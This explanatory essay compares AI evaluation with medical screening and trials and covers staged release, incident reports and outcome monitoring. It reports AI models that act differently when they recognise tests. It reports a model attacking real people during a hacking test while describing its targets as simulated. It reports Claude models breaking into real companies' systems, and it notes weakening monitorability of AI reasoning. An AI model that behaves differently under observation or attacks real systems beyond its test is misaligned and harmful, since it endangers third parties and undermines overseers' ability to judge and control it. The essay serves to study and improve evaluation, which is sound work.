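Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they recognise tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The share for earlier models was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the audit's other results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

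A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, without good grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model appears to believe nothing is real.

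### Many uses, and harms that no trial can measure

CAD for TB has a single purpose, so WHO can specify how accurate it should be. A general-purpose model might help with a tax return, a bomb threat or a school essay. These uses differ in their error rates, consequences and alternatives, so no single equivalent of prevalence or usual care can be put into a formula.

Schwartz and Waters compare most current AI evaluation to a clinical trial, because both take place under controlled conditions, and argue that AI also needs something like epidemiology. The comparison is too generous to benchmarks, which are closer to studies of CAD on stored X-rays than to trials that follow what happens to patients. AI evaluation often lacks an equivalent of clinical trials as well as of epidemiology.

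One solution is to make a narrower claim. A hospital can test whether a model is safe for summarising discharge letters, with its own staff checking the summaries, and a good result would be useful even though the test did not cover bomb threats. But a developer that releases a model to the public cannot test every use this way, because it does not know all the uses in advance.

Even a narrow claim about catastrophic harm cannot be tested directly. A trial would require giving a dangerous model to some aspiring terrorists and withholding it from others, which would be unethical. It would also be uninformative if catastrophes were so rare that neither group was likely to cause one. Researchers therefore have to use surrogates, such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory tasks, and they cannot check how well a surrogate predicts a catastrophe.

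Even testing a surrogate can be dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. It tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran before resuming most of its work.

### Staged release, incident reports and monitoring

A developer can release a system to a small group, watch for failures and then expand, using the rule of three to judge how fast it can safely expand. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The developer should then be prepared for up to about 30 failures if the next stage has 10,000 uses, or about 300 if it has 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each failure would be.

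A developer that chooses at random who gets access first, as in a stepped-wedge trial, can measure benefit and harm at the same time.

Staged release also requires a way to undo a release. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo could stop its freeway rides across the country within days while its cars kept running elsewhere. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Staged release also offers little protection if the first failure is catastrophic, or if someone with early access uses the model for an attack that takes a year to prepare.

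Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but a count of incidents means little without the number of chances for one to occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought internet access was possible. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed.

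The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is much more informative about what happens when a model in a hacking test has internet access, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other situations.

The search also works like a screening programme. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them. The filter may have missed some incidents, and a Claude model reviewing a transcript might overlook the same things as the Claude model that acted in it. Anthropic could estimate how many incidents the filter missed by having people check a random sample of the transcripts it cleared, as a TB programme can test some of the people with low CAD scores.

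Outcome monitoring goes further by measuring what happened to people. Waymo's comparison is possible because crashes are usually noticed and the police already record those involving human drivers. Few uses of chatbots have comparable data. A company can see that its chatbot told someone to stay at home, but not whether that person was in hospital the next day. Linking conversations to outcomes would require patients' consent and access to their health records, which a health service could arrange more easily than an AI company.

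UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers often use one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning, which works less well if the reasoning no longer reveals what the reviewed system is doing.

The best available outcome data on catastrophes come from near misses, such as a model breaking into a real system without causing serious damage. These are more common than catastrophes, so developers can learn from them sooner and see whether their rate is falling. But a falling rate is reassuring only if near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. A company might eliminate the configuration errors that led to all four of Anthropic's incidents without reducing the risk that someone uses a model to attack a power grid.
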